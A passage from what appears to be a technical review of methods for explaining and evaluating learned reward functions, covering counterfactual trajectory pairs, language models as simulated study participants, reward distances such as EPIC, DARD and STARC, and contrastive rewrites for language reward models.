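|---|---|---|
| Validity | A large difference in reward | The absolute difference between the two averages |
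| Proximity | Similar behaviour | The distance from each step to the closest step in the other trajectory |
| Diversity | A pair unlike the earlier ones | Differences in length and starting time, plus a bonus for the rarer direction (counterfactual better or worse) |
| State importance | A start where the choice of action matters | The entropy of the policy's action probabilities |
| Realisticness | A counterfactual that a trained policy might produce | The counterfactual's average reward minus the original's |
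| Sparsity | Short trajectories | The combined length |

The program rescales each criterion to run from about 0 to 1, reversing those where less is better, and adds them up:

quality = Σ (weight of criterion × rescaled score).

Some of these measures can give low scores to useful comparisons. Comparing the wet and dry corridors would expose the fault in the learned reward, but the pair has a validity of zero under that reward, the lowest possible score. A search for large differences in reward tends to miss features that the reward wrongly ignores, as HIGHLIGHTS does.

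Realisticness also overlaps with validity. If d is the counterfactual's average reward minus the original's, realisticness is d and validity is |d|. With equal weights and before rescaling, their sum is 2d when d is positive and zero otherwise. The search therefore favours counterfactuals with a higher average reward than the agent's own behaviour.

The measure of state importance may have the wrong sign. Wehner and colleagues want pairs to start in states where the policy strongly prefers some actions, and they describe their measure as negative entropy. But the formula they give, −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), is ordinary entropy, which is highest when the policy has no preference. With two actions, it is 0.69 for a 50–50 choice and 0.06 for a 99–1 choice. If the program maximises the formula as printed, it picks the states where the policy's preference is weakest.

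Diversity matters most for coverage, and the researchers introduce it to cover the space of possible variables. But it compares only the lengths, starting times and directions of trajectories, not what happens in them. A thousand pairs could vary in all three and never show a wet floor. Diversity also had little influence on the search. A pair picked at random would beat about half of the candidates on each measure. In a test with 1,000 random sets of weights, the selected pair beat an average of 83% of the candidates on state importance and 80% on validity, but only 37% on diversity.

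### Generating the pairs

The more thorough of the two search methods is Monte Carlo Trajectory Optimization, an adaptation of the tree search that game-playing programs use. It begins at one step of the agent's run and builds the counterfactual one action at a time, with stopping as one of the available actions. To choose each action, it runs ten rounds of search. In each round, it picks a promising or little-explored branch, extends it by one action, completes it with random actions, calculates the quality of the resulting pair, and updates its estimates for the actions that led there. It then takes the action with the highest estimate. The program repeats this process from every step of the run and keeps the best pair.

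The simpler method, Deviate and Continue, samples three moves from the agent's policy that lead away from the original path. It then follows the policy, with a 55% chance of stopping at each step. It also tries every starting step and keeps the pair with the highest quality. In both methods, the original piece is as long as the counterfactual, so ranking the two by average gives the same order as ranking them by total.

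The baseline was a random generator. It starts anywhere in the run, takes uniformly random actions, and stops with 15% probability at each step. Wehner and colleagues compared the three generators on 1,000 pairs each, with different random weights for every pair.

| | Tree search | Deviate and Continue | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average quality | 1.44 | 1.32 | 1.10 |
| Seconds per pair | 14.86 | 5.46 | 0.04 |
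| Average length in steps | 2.76 | 4.96 | 7.41 |
| Average starting step (of 75) | 20.96 | 20.45 | 42.58 |

The differences in quality were significant. Tree search produced higher-quality pairs mainly because it did better on realisticness, while Deviate and Continue did slightly better on validity and state importance. Generating 1,000 pairs takes about four hours with tree search, an hour and a half with Deviate and Continue, and 40 seconds with the random generator.

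Trajectories of fewer than three steps can't show much of a plan, even though multi-step behaviour was one of the reasons for using trajectories. The two search methods also leave out behaviour that the agent avoids. Tree search ignores any action with a probability of 0.3% or less under the policy, and Deviate and Continue samples its actions from the policy. Only the random generator regularly shows the rewards for actions the agent would almost never take, which could matter to someone who wants to reuse the reward function with a different agent.

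### A neural network as the reader

The experiments used Emergency, a small gridworld in which an agent has 75 steps to rescue seven people from a burning building. The true reward is 10 points per rescue and 1 point for each step spent at a fire extinguisher. The people, the obstacles and the agent start in random positions. The evaluation had six steps:

1. Train a policy on the true reward and record 1,000 of its runs as demonstrations.
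2. Learn a reward from these demonstrations by adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which sets up a contest between a reward function and a policy. The reward function learns to score the demonstrations above the policy's behaviour, and the policy learns to score higher.
3. Record 1,000 runs of the new policy and have each generator make one pair from each run.
4. Describe both trajectories in each pair with 46 handcrafted features, such as the number of people rescued, the steps spent at the extinguisher and the distance to the nearest person.
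5. Train a four-layer neural network on 800 pairs from one generator, with the average rewards as the answers.
6. Measure the Pearson correlation between the network's predictions and the learned reward on 600 unseen pairs pooled from all three generators.

The network M learns two tasks at once. In the single task, it predicts the reward R of each trajectory, and in the contrastive task it predicts the difference between them:

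single loss = (M(t_org) − R(t_org))² + (M(t_cf) − R(t_cf))²

contrastive loss = [(M(t_org) − M(t_cf)) − (R(t_org) − R(t_cf))]².

If the true averages are 3 and 1 and the network predicts 4 and 2, the single loss is 1 + 1 = 2, but the contrastive loss is 0 because the predicted difference is correct. Wehner and colleagues included both tasks because people learn from the contrast between two cases and from each case separately.

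Pearson correlation doesn't change when rewards are multiplied by a positive number or a constant is added, and neither change affects behaviour here because every run lasts 75 steps. But potential-based shaping can change the correlation, so a reader who understood everything that affects behaviour could still score low by failing to predict how the function spreads reward over individual steps.

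The researchers trained ten networks per generator. Networks trained on pairs from tree search had the highest average correlation in both tasks. Those trained on Deviate and Continue did significantly worse (p < 0.001), and those trained on random pairs did much worse still. No correlation exceeded 0.60, and at that level the predictions account for only 36% of the variance in the rewards. If both the predictions and the rewards followed bell curves, a network with a correlation of 0.60 would put two random trajectories in the right order about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

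### What the test pairs represent

The 600 test pairs were the 200 left over from each generator after training, so two-thirds of them came from generators that a given network had not trained on. The starting positions also varied between runs. Wehner and colleagues conclude that the networks learned some aspects of the reward that hold across different kinds of trajectory.

However, the pool is not a sample of everything the reward function might score, because a search selected two-thirds of the pairs, largely for big differences in reward. The selected pairs are mostly short and start early in the run, when rewards fluctuate more. The networks trained on random pairs may have been at a disadvantage because their training data differed from most of the test pairs. Pooling also gives more influence to pairs with widely varying rewards. If two groups have the same size and similar average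 rewards, but one has three times the standard deviation of the other, it contributes nine times as much to the variance that the predictions have to match.

The random generator picks its starting points uniformly, so the original halves of its pairs are roughly a fair sample of short stretches from the agent's runs. The paper reports only the correlation for the pool, but a separate one for these halves would show how well a network predicts the reward on ordinary behaviour after optimisation, which is one of the test distributions an owner might care about.

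Wehner and colleagues suggest that the correlation may have stopped at 0.60 because there were too few training pairs, the 46 features lost information, or the pairs covered too few of the situations in the environment. The learned reward was also noisy and often gave different scores to apparently similar situations. Further tests could separate these causes. If the correlation kept rising with more pairs from the same generator, sample size would be part of the problem. Another network could be trained on a broad random sample of trajectories, with the same features and number of examples. If it did much better on the same test, the likely cause would be poor coverage. If it also stopped near 0.60, the features or the noise would be more likely.

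The handcrafted features also give the network help that an owner might not have. Two of them, rescues and steps at the extinguisher, correspond exactly to the two terms of the true reward. But if the learned reward depends on something missing from the list, the network may be unable to learn that dependence from any number of pairs, even though a person watching the same trajectories might notice it.

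The experiments did not test whether the pairs reveal a fault in the reward. A network can accurately predict a faulty reward without any information about what the reward should be. To find the fault, an owner has to compare the reward with what they want, and a moderate correlation could be enough if it reflects knowledge of the one feature that went wrong.

### A different reader changes the ranking

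The choice of criteria also depends on the reader. To measure the criteria's effects, Wehner and colleagues drew 30 random sets of weights for them, generated 1,000 pairs with each set, and trained ten networks on 800 of the pairs. They correlated each criterion's weight with how well the networks predicted rewards. They repeated this with Deviate and Continue as the generator and with linear regression as the proxy reader.

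| Proxy reader | Generator | Most helpful | Least helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | Tree search | Validity | Sparsity |
| Neural network | Deviate and Continue | Validity, and realisticness for single predictions | State importance |
| Linear model | Tree search | Realisticness | None clearly unhelpful |
| Linear model | Deviate and Continue | Realisticness for single predictions, validity for contrastive ones | State importance |

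Validity helped in every case, which makes sense because larger differences give the proxy reader a wider range of answers to learn from. The smaller effects are uncertain because, with 30 sets of weights, a correlation has to exceed about 0.36 to be significant at the 5% level.

According to the paper's main text, the same weights worked best for both search methods: 0.98 for validity and proximity, 0.85 for sparsity, 0.58 for diversity, 0.53 for state importance and 0.30 for realisticness. But in the appendix, the two methods share a best set only for single predictions. For contrastive predictions, the best set for Deviate and Continue gave 0.99 to sparsity, 0.90 to validity and 0.66 to proximity. Three of the four least informative sets gave state importance a weight above 0.9, as one might expect if that measure picks indecisive moments.

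The ranking of the two search methods also reversed with the linear model, which learned most from Deviate and Continue, less from tree search and least from random pairs, with correlations between 0.1 and 0.4. Wehner and colleagues acknowledge that this casts doubt on tree search as the best generator, but they consider the evidence weak because the linear model did so badly overall. The reversal still matters when choosing explanations for people, who may differ from a neural network more than a linear model does. The researchers also doubt that the sparsity result applies to people, because a network, unlike a person, can compare dozens of features at once.

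A proxy reader that suits one task may not suit another. In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) summarised an agent's policy by selecting examples of its behaviour for two kinds of simulated reader, one that infers the agent's reward and one that imitates what the agent did in similar states. Simulated readers reconstructed the policy less accurately from examples chosen for the other kind. In an experiment with people, participants reasoned differently in different contexts, and matching the examples to their reasoning could improve their performance.

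### Language models as study participants

A person would need more than 13 hours to study 800 pairs at a minute each. Language models are a more natural substitute for a participant because they can read roughly the same material, learn from a few examples and answer the same questions.

In *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024) had seven language models repeat a human study by Celar and Byrne. Participants in the original study saw an app's decisions with either causal or counterfactual explanations. The app decided either whether someone was over the alcohol limit for driving, a familiar question, or whether a chemical was safe, an unfamiliar one. Participants rated how helpful the explanations were in 16 cases, predicted the app's decisions in 16 new cases without explanations, and rated their confidence.

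The two best models matched six of the nine statistical conclusions from the human study. A model with an independent 50% chance of matching each conclusion would match at least six about a quarter of the time, so this is modest evidence. Agreement was perfect for the predictions but poor for the confidence ratings. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 agreed with people more often than the 70-billion-parameter version.

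The prediction result is encouraging for reward explanations, which are usually meant to help people predict. But a model can match people's conclusions more easily than their scores. The best model's accuracy differed noticeably from people's, especially for the chemicals, and an unfamiliar learned reward is probably more like the chemicals than the alcohol limit. Bombassei De Bona and colleagues also warn that the original study may have been in the models' training data.

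*ConSim* (2025) uses language models to compare concept-based explanations. It cites this replication as evidence that results from language models tend to correlate with results from people, but describes the models as an approximation that can justify a later user study and cannot replace it.

### How often the rankings agree

In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, a much larger comparison, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) adapted five human studies for 14 language models that can also process images. They checked whether the models ranked the explanations in the same order as people did. The table shows rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse order.

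| Study | What the explanations were for | Average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | Predicting outcomes in new cases | 0.71 | −0.50 to 1.00 |
| Reliance | Knowing when to follow an AI's advice | 0.67 | 0.50 to 1.00 |
| Engagement | Persuading people to see a film | 0.76 | 0.41 to 0.90 |
| Model improvement | Making a classifier more accurate | 0.57 | −0.50 to 1.00 |
| Recourse | Getting people to act on a loan rejection | 0.51 | 0.15 to 0.76 |

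The overall average was 0.65, but the recourse figure is not a direct comparison with people's ratings. It measures whether the models were more willing to carry out plans that required smaller changes, a tendency the original study found in people. The average of the other four studies was 0.68.

The teaching study is closest to the work on trajectory pairs. In the original study, people learned about blood alcohol and then made predictions for new cases, getting 63.6% right after counterfactual explanations, 61.4% after causal ones and 59.0% without explanations. Because the models might already know the formula for blood alcohol, Kenny and colleagues invented a new rule with five anonymous features. They showed each model five labelled examples, hand-picked so that each counterfactual changed a different feature, and then tested it on 300 questions sampled at random from the same artificial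 domain.

Eight of the 14 models reproduced the human order exactly. A random order of three conditions would match one time in six, or for about two of the 14 models, though models with similar training may well succeed or fail together. The counterfactual condition contained twice as many labelled cases as the other two because each altered case came with its own outcome, so some of its advantage may have come from the extra data. The models and the people also learned about different domains, so the agreement concerns the general ranking of the formats, not how well anyone learned a particular rule.

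Models that did well on one study could do poorly on another. Claude 4.8 Opus and Claude 4.6 Sonnet matched the human order exactly for teaching and reliance but scored −0.50 on model improvement. The model-improvement study, in which 70 healthcare professionals edited a classifier's training data, is perhaps the closest of the five to correcting a reward. Kenny and colleagues also used a language model to review 420 of the models' responses and found that 21% contradicted the numbers or rules the models had been given. In a task about classifying short biographies, the models were so accurate without help that explanations could improve their answers only slightly. The same could happen with explanations of rewards for text.

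Kenny and colleagues also work out when a ranking survives the differences between models and people. Let μᵢ be people's average score with explanation i, and let the model's average be μᵢ + εᵢ. The model is certain to put explanations i and j in the human order if

|εᵢ − εⱼ| < |μᵢ − μⱼ|.

A model ranks two explanations in the same order as people do if its errors on the two differ by less than the gap between people's scores. Suppose people score 70% and 60% with two explanations, and a model scores 95% and 80%. The model's errors are 25 and 20 points, a difference of 5, which is less than the human gap of 10, so the order is right. If people instead score 62% and 60%, and the model scores 82% and 85%, the errors still differ by 5 points but the human gap is only 2, and the order is reversed. Consistent with this, more models reproduced the human order when the gap between people's scores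 was larger (a correlation of 0.54 across 26 comparisons). Trained models are therefore most reliable as proxy readers for differences that a small user study could also detect.

Collecting more answers from a model can make its ranking more stable, but the model can still be consistently wrong about people. With 100 responses per condition, the models recovered an average of 93.4% of the comparisons in their own full results, and with 300 they recovered 96.7%.

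Researchers also disagree about how sensitive the answers are to the prompt's details. When Kenny and colleagues replaced a few words in the teaching prompts, GPT-5 mini's most common answer stayed the same for 148 of 150 combinations of question and condition. But *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026) summarises other research in which simulated behaviour depended on the phrasing, the order of the options and the persona the model was told to adopt. It argues that researchers must show that simulated behaviour matches people's behaviour before using it to draw conclusions about people.

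Studies outside explainable AI also give reasons for caution. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, compared GPT-4o with 30 people and found signs of bias and a lack of depth that kept it from simulating them accurately. They present this as a case study of methodological problems, not a general verdict on simulated participants. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) argues more broadly that language models cannot stand in for people in new situations too far from their training data. The invented rule in the teaching study is some evidence against this, but the task was still a short prediction exercise of a familiar kind.

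Neither Kenny and colleagues nor Bombassei De Bona and colleagues repeated a human study that involved explanations of a reward function. Their results are also not evidence about the small networks that Wehner and colleagues trained, which learn in a different way, and that paper has no human results for trajectory pairs to compare the networks with. The goal-identification study by Towers and colleagues would be a good first test of a proxy reader, because the gap in people's accuracy between videos and saliency maps was more than six times as large as the gap between the best and worst conditions in the teaching study. If a proxy reader could not reproduce a difference that large, there would be little reason to trust its choice between two generators of trajectory pairs.

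## Numerical distances between reward functions

Differences due only to shaping can lower the correlation that Wehner and colleagues used to score their proxy readers. Researchers who test reward-learning algorithms face the same problem when they compare a learned reward with the true one. Since 2020, they have developed distances that account for shaping and can be computed without training an agent.

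Such a distance could also score a person's understanding. An evaluator would show someone an explanation, work out which reward function the person now believes is the real one, and measure how far it is from the actual one. No study found for this report scores people with any of the distances below, so this is a possible use rather than an established method. *Skill-Based Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Reward Matching* (2022) lists benchmarking algorithms and evaluating learned rewards as the typical uses of EPIC, the oldest of these distances.

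### How EPIC works

EPIC stands for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. Gleave and colleagues compute it from transitions, which are single steps from a state s to a next state s′ by an action a. There are three steps:

1. Remove the shaping by replacing each reward function R with a canonical version,

   C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

   where the states S and S′ and the action A are random and independent of each other.
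2. Draw transitions from a chosen "coverage distribution" and compute the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards.
3. Convert the correlation to a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). This is 0 for a perfect correlation, about 0.71 for none, and 1 for a perfect negative correlation.

"Coverage" here refers to the transitions on which someone compares the rewards, not to how much of the input range an explanation addresses.

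The first step reduces a reward made up only of shaping to 0. Suppose a robot can be in a hall or a doorway, and there is no discounting. It gets 10 points for moving to the doorway, loses 10 for moving back, and gets 0 for staying put. The average reward over random next places is 5 from the hall, −5 from the doorway and 0 overall. The canonical reward for moving to the doorway is therefore 10 − 5 − 5 − 0 = 0, and the canonical rewards for the other moves are also 0. The correlation in the second step is unaffected by scale and added constants, so rewards that are equivalent in Gleave and colleagues' sense always have a distance of 0.

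A small distance also limits how badly things can go if someone optimises the wrong reward. Let regret be the return lost, as measured by one reward, by following the policy that is optimal for the other. Gleave and colleagues prove that

regret ≤ 16 × K × (size of the reward) × distance / (1 − γ).

K measures how well the coverage distribution matches the two optimal policies. If neither policy makes any transition more than three times as often as it appears in the coverage distribution, K can be 3. If a policy makes a transition that never appears there, no value of K is large enough and the guarantee does not apply.

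Even with K = 1, the bound is loose. For a reward of typical size 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and a distance of 0.05, it allows a regret of 80 points, while a policy that earned 1 point at every step would collect 100 in total. The bound shows that regret vanishes as the distance approaches zero, but it is not very informative at a distance of 0.05.

### The distance for the careless owner

The careless owner believes that the delivery robot's learned reward includes the intended 4-point penalty for wet floors. If each minute of a trip counts as one transition for EPIC, moving along a dry corridor scores −1 under both the believed and the learned reward, and the final minute, which includes the delivery, scores 10 − 1 = 9 under both. Only a wet crossing differs, scoring −5 under the believed reward and −1 under the learned one. Both rewards depend only on the place the robot enters, so EPIC's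 canonical transformation subtracts a constant from each, which leaves their correlation unchanged.

The table gives the distance for four coverage distributions. In the first three, dry trips take six minutes and trips with a wet shortcut take four.

| Source of the transitions | Wet crossings | Deliveries | Correlation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dry building | 0% | 17% | 1 | 0 |
| The building with 5% wet short cuts | 0.8% | 17% | 0.995 | 0.05 |
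| The building with 60% wet short cuts | 12.5% | 21% | 0.958 | 0.15 |
| Twenty-minute trips, half of the minutes on wet floors | 50% | 5% | 0.805 | 0.31 |

The owner believes the same thing in every row, so an evaluator who reported only "a distance of 0" or "a distance of 0.31" would mostly be reporting which building they had chosen. Stating the coverage distribution makes that choice visible, but the formula doesn't determine which building is right.

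The distance can also be zero for a mistake that matters in every building. Suppose another owner thinks the robot gains a point per minute instead of losing one, and is right about everything else. This adds 2 points to every transition, so the correlation is still 1. But the task ends at the door, so a robot that gained a point per minute would put off its delivery for as long as possible. The distance detects the mistake only if the coverage distribution includes time after the delivery, when both rewards are zero.

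Gleave and colleagues tested how much the choice of distribution matters in a simulated maze, where an agent must get around a wall to reach a goal. They drew transitions from a random policy, an expert, and a mixture of the two. For each of four learned rewards, the distance from the true reward varied by less than a factor of two across the three distributions, and the ranking stayed the same. They also designed a reward called Mirage to make the method fail. It matches the true reward except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal.

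| Reward | Random policy | Expert | Mixture | Return after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00006 | 0.00005 | 0.00004 | −5.19 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

The last column shows the true return of policies trained on each reward. On the expert's transitions, Mirage is indistinguishable from the true reward. On random transitions, it is a quarter as far from the true reward as the preference-based reward is, even though the preference-based reward trains good policies. Only the mixture includes both transitions around the wall and enough transitions away from the goal to reveal the false spot. Gleave and colleagues conclude that any method that treats the reward as a black box can predict only what happens on the transitions it visits. They recommend a distribution that broadly covers plausible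 transitions.

However, they knew where the false spot was when they built the mixture. Someone explaining an unfamiliar learned reward would have to find a suitable mixture without knowing that.

### Transitions that cannot happen

The averages in EPIC's first step pair every state with every other state, including pairs the agent cannot move between. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, give the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. The data used to train a reward function contains nothing like this, so the learned reward for such a move is likely to be arbitrary, and the error affects the distance EPIC computes.

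Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance or DARD, uses a model of the environment's dynamics to pick the next states. The transformation becomes

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)],

where S′ is a state the agent could reach from s, and S″ is one it could reach from s′. The correlation and the conversion to a distance are the same as in EPIC. The last term can still contain an impossible transition, because S″ follows from s′ and not from S′, but the two states are at least close together. In simulations of navigation and of a robot arm, Wulfe and colleagues found that DARD predicted the performance of trained policies significantly better than the alternatives when the rewards were learned.

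This is an improvement for scoring a person, because a reader who understood everything the reward does on feasible trips shouldn't lose marks over impossible moves such as teleportation. However, DARD assumes the dynamics will stay roughly the same. EPIC includes impossible transitions because they may become possible if the environment changes. In one of Gleave and colleagues' small grids, two rewards make the same policy optimal when every move succeeds, but different policies optimal when the agent may slip. The EPIC distance between them is 0.27. If both the recorded transitions and the model come from the dry building, DARD would give the careless owner a distance of 0, just as EPIC did.

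### What STARC proves about regret

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances with stronger guarantees. The name is short for Standardised Reward Comparison. A STARC distance also removes differences in how a reward spreads points among the possible outcomes of an action, as long as the average is the same. It takes three steps:

1. Transform each reward so that shaping and such redistribution no longer matter.
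2. Divide the result by its overall size, so that scale no longer matters.
3. Measure the distance between the two results.

One way to carry out the first step is to fix any policy π, such as random action, and compute

C(R)(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′)] − V(s),

where V(s) is the return expected from state s under π. This is how much better or worse it is to take action a once than to follow π from the start.

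Skalse and colleagues prove two results about the STARC distance between two reward functions in environments with finitely many states and actions. Suppose someone switches to a policy whose return under the second reward is at least as high. The largest possible loss under the first reward, as a share of the range of available returns, is at most one constant times the distance and at least another constant times it. A small distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss, and the distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies identically. Any other distance with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors.

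EPIC has neither property. Its bound on regret depends on the size of the reward, which can be very large even when the best and worst policies earn nearly the same. EPIC can also give a positive distance to two rewards that rank all policies identically under any dynamics. DARD lacks the second property in an environment where the agent cycles through three states whatever it does. Two rewards that are zero on every possible transition but differ on impossible ones can have a positive DARD distance, even though no policy earns anything under either. Gleave and colleagues had argued that no distance could guarantee a minimum regret in arbitrary environments. The STARC result is consistent with this because each STARC distance is specific to one environment.

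The evaluator's main choice is therefore the environment. In the dry building, the careless owner's reward and the learned reward rank all policies identically, so their STARC distance is zero. The distance is positive in a building with wet short cuts, even rare ones. Likewise, a penalty of 4 points per crossing and one of 8 points per slip are at distance zero if the robot slips on half its crossings, but not in a building with better flooring, where it slips less often.

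Skalse and colleagues also compared the distances on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a STARC distance that measured size and distance in the same way. An apparently minor change, using a different measure of size and distance, reduced the correlation for EPIC's transformation to 0.052.

In large environments, an evaluator can only estimate V and the distance from samples. Skalse and colleagues did this for a simulated robot arm. They estimated the distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it as 0.90, when the correct value is 0. For the exact opposite of the true reward, the estimate was 1.71, when the correct value is 2. They point out that the estimates still rank the rewards correctly, which is enough for choosing between algorithms. But a person who understood the reward perfectly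 might score 0.90, so an evaluator would need to measure what a perfect answer scores before interpreting that number.

### Distances from limited data

Since 2025, research has mainly focused on computing distances from incomplete data. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) addresses rewards that are known only for recorded transitions. A 10 × 10 grid has 10,000 pairs of a starting and a next square, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of these moves, so most of the terms in EPIC's averages are missing.

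Nyanhongo and colleagues demonstrate the effect with eight states and a constant reward altered by random shaping. The canonical value should always be 0. Over 1,000 random shapings, its standard deviation was 0 with all transitions available, 2.84 with about a third missing, and 7.36 with 77% missing. Their own distance, SRRD, adds further averages over states that follow one another in the data, so the shaping largely cancels even when many transitions are missing. They report that SRRD outperformed EPIC and DARD on sparse data in tests ranging from gridworlds to the strategy game StarCraft II. They object that computing V for STARC can take about as much work as the policy training that these distances are meant to avoid.

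If an evaluator scored people by asking them to rate individual transitions, many ratings would be missing, because nobody will rate thousands of them. Asking for feature weights instead would avoid this problem, since a weighted sum gives a value for every transition.

*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) considers several other distances, including one that is zero whenever two rewards have the same optimal policies in a given environment. This distance would suit an evaluator who only cares whether a person knows what the robot will do in that environment. If the only choice is between the four-minute wet route and the six-minute dry one, an owner who thinks there is a wet-floor penalty of 1.5 points gets a perfect score, even though the learned reward has no such penalty.

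### Finding out which reward a person believes in

EPIC and DARD can be used to test an explanation even though, as Muslimani and colleagues object, they need a true reward. The learned reward serves as the reference, and the evaluator can compute it for any input, whether or not it is a good reward.

Of the two reward functions, the person's is harder to obtain. One option is to ask for it directly. In their feature-selection test, Sanneman and Shah also planned to ask people for the relative weights of the features they picked. Computing a distance would require the same answers, but unlike an overlap score, the distance would reflect how much each error changes the reward on the chosen transitions.

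Another option is to infer the reward from people's choices between trajectories. Two recent studies of learning algorithms come close to this. In *CRED* (2026), instructions described what a robot should prioritize, such as avoiding grass because crossing it uses more energy. A program inferred a reward from people's choices, and the researchers correlated this reward with the weights behind the instructions. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), people watched three trajectories chosen under the true reward, and a program then inferred their reward from their answers to ten questions per task.

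Both studies used the result to judge the algorithm, although a poor match could also mean that people misunderstood the instructions or the trajectories. An experiment on explanations could instead keep the algorithm fixed and give different groups different explanations.

Eliciting a reward function from people would add errors. People seldom have one in mind, and someone who has learned that "wet floors don't matter much" may make up a number when asked for one. Inferring the number from their choices instead requires an assumption about how people choose. In *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions*, Knox and colleagues show that this assumption affects the quality of the learned reward. They found that people's preferences fit a model based on regret better than one based on the total reward within each clip.

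The difference could distort a test of the delivery robot's owner. Suppose the owner believes a wet crossing loses the robot 3 points, and compares two two-minute clips. In one, the robot crosses a wet floor and gets two minutes closer to the door. In the other, it stays dry and gets two minutes further away. The owner can sensibly prefer the wet clip, because it leaves the robot four minutes closer to the door than the dry clip does. A program that assumes people add up the reward within each clip would infer that the owner thinks wet floors earn a bonus.

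Because EPIC obeys the triangle inequality, an evaluator can at least bound the error from elicitation. If the elicited reward is within 0.1 of what the person believes, a measured distance of 0.15 means the true distance is between 0.05 and 0.25. To estimate the 0.1, the evaluator could test people who have the exact weights in front of them, since any distance measured for them would come from the elicitation.

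Even with better elicitation, the distance can understate errors confined to a few transitions. In the building with 5% wet short cuts, the careless owner's distance was 0.05. An owner whose beliefs are off by about 0.4 points in random directions at every step would get the same distance but would usually predict the robot's route correctly, while the careless owner would be wrong at every wet short cut. Breaking the result down by kind of transition would distinguish the two owners, but EPIC's correlation is undefined for wet crossings alone because the learned reward gives them all the same value. The evaluator would instead have to put the person's reward on the learned reward's scale and report the error in points separately for dry steps, wet crossings and deliveries.

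## Tests of explanations for language reward models

An evaluator can sort a delivery robot's steps into dry steps, wet crossings and deliveries, and check a person's beliefs about each kind, but nobody can make such a list for text. A reward model scores a language model's response to a prompt, and that response can be any sequence of tokens, which are words or word fragments. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about 16 billion possible two-token responses.

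The scores also mean little on their own. Developers usually fit reward models with the Bradley-Terry formula, which uses only the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Adding 10 points to every response to a prompt would not change the model's predictions. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) gave ten reward models the same question and the same one-token answers. The average score was −30.4 for one model and 16.6 for another. A useful explanation therefore has to show why one response scored higher than another, or what would change the score. Most researchers look for the answer by altering responses and scoring them again.

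### Rewrites that flip a preference

Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, explain one comparison by making many similar ones. They start with a prompt and two responses that the reward model has scored. GPT-4o then rewrites each response 15 times, once for each attribute on a fixed list that includes harmlessness, clarity, correctness and verbosity. Each rewrite takes two steps:

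1. GPT-4o picks out the words in the response that are relevant to the attribute.
2. It changes the response around those words, making the higher-scoring response worse on that attribute or the lower-scoring one better.

The reward model then compares the rewritten response with the other original response. Jiang and colleagues call rewrites that flip the preference "counterfactuals" and the rest "semifactuals".

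They define "coverage" as the share of comparisons in which at least one rewrite is a counterfactual. They drew 150 comparisons from each of three public collections of human preferences and explained the choices of three fairly small reward models. Their method found counterfactuals for both responses in 69% of comparisons about harmless behaviour, 80% of those about helpfulness and 33% of those from the third collection, HelpSteer2. Two simpler ways of rewriting never exceeded 26%. These figures measure how often the search succeeds, not how much of the input range the explanation addresses. With 15 attempts, coverage can be high even when few rewrites flip the preference. If each rewrite had an independent 10% chance of flipping it, at least one would succeed 79% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁵).

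To describe a model's behaviour across a whole dataset, Jiang and colleagues calculate a preference flip rate for each attribute:

flip rate = comparisons in which the attribute's rewrite flips the preference / all comparisons tested.

They sampled 500 comparisons per dataset and kept only those in which all three reward models chose the same response, so that the models could share one set of rewrites. This makes the flip rates easier to compare, but it also discards every comparison on which the models disagree, and these may matter most to someone choosing a model.

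One result supports the method. Only one of the three models had trained on the harmlessness data. When the attributes were ranked by flip rate for the higher-scoring responses in that data, those related to harm were near the top for this model, as one would expect from its training. Its ranking was very different from those of the other two models (rank correlations of 0.16 and 0.10, compared with 0.68 between the other two).

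A flip rate is still hard to interpret, because it depends on the gap between the two original scores. A rewrite that lowers the higher score by 1.5 points flips a comparison between 3 and 2 but not one between 3 and 1. When Jiang and colleagues improved the lower-scoring responses in HelpSteer2, one model had much higher flip rates than the others on every attribute. That model may have been more sensitive to all 15 attributes or have given the original responses closer scores.

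The rewriting instructions tell GPT-4o to make the response better or worse than the other response overall, as well as on the chosen attribute, so a flip attributed to clarity may have another cause. The list of attributes may also suit the test datasets better than others, because Jiang and colleagues built it partly by asking GPT-4o what might explain the preferences in their own test comparisons.

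### A typical example and a measured rate

Jiang and colleagues also select "representative examples" automatically. For each comparison, they rank the 15 attributes by how far the rewrites moved the scores towards a flip. They calculate the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between this ranking and the ranking by flip rate across the dataset. They treat the comparison with the highest correlation as the most representative. If both responses matter, they add the two correlations.

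An example chosen this way shows the model's typical behaviour but is a poor guide to rare behaviour, because any comparison with an unusual pattern gets a low correlation. If a reward model responded mainly to harmlessness on most prompts but to a confident tone on medical ones, the procedure would tend not to choose the medical prompts. The reader would see an accurate explanation and have no reason to expect the exception.

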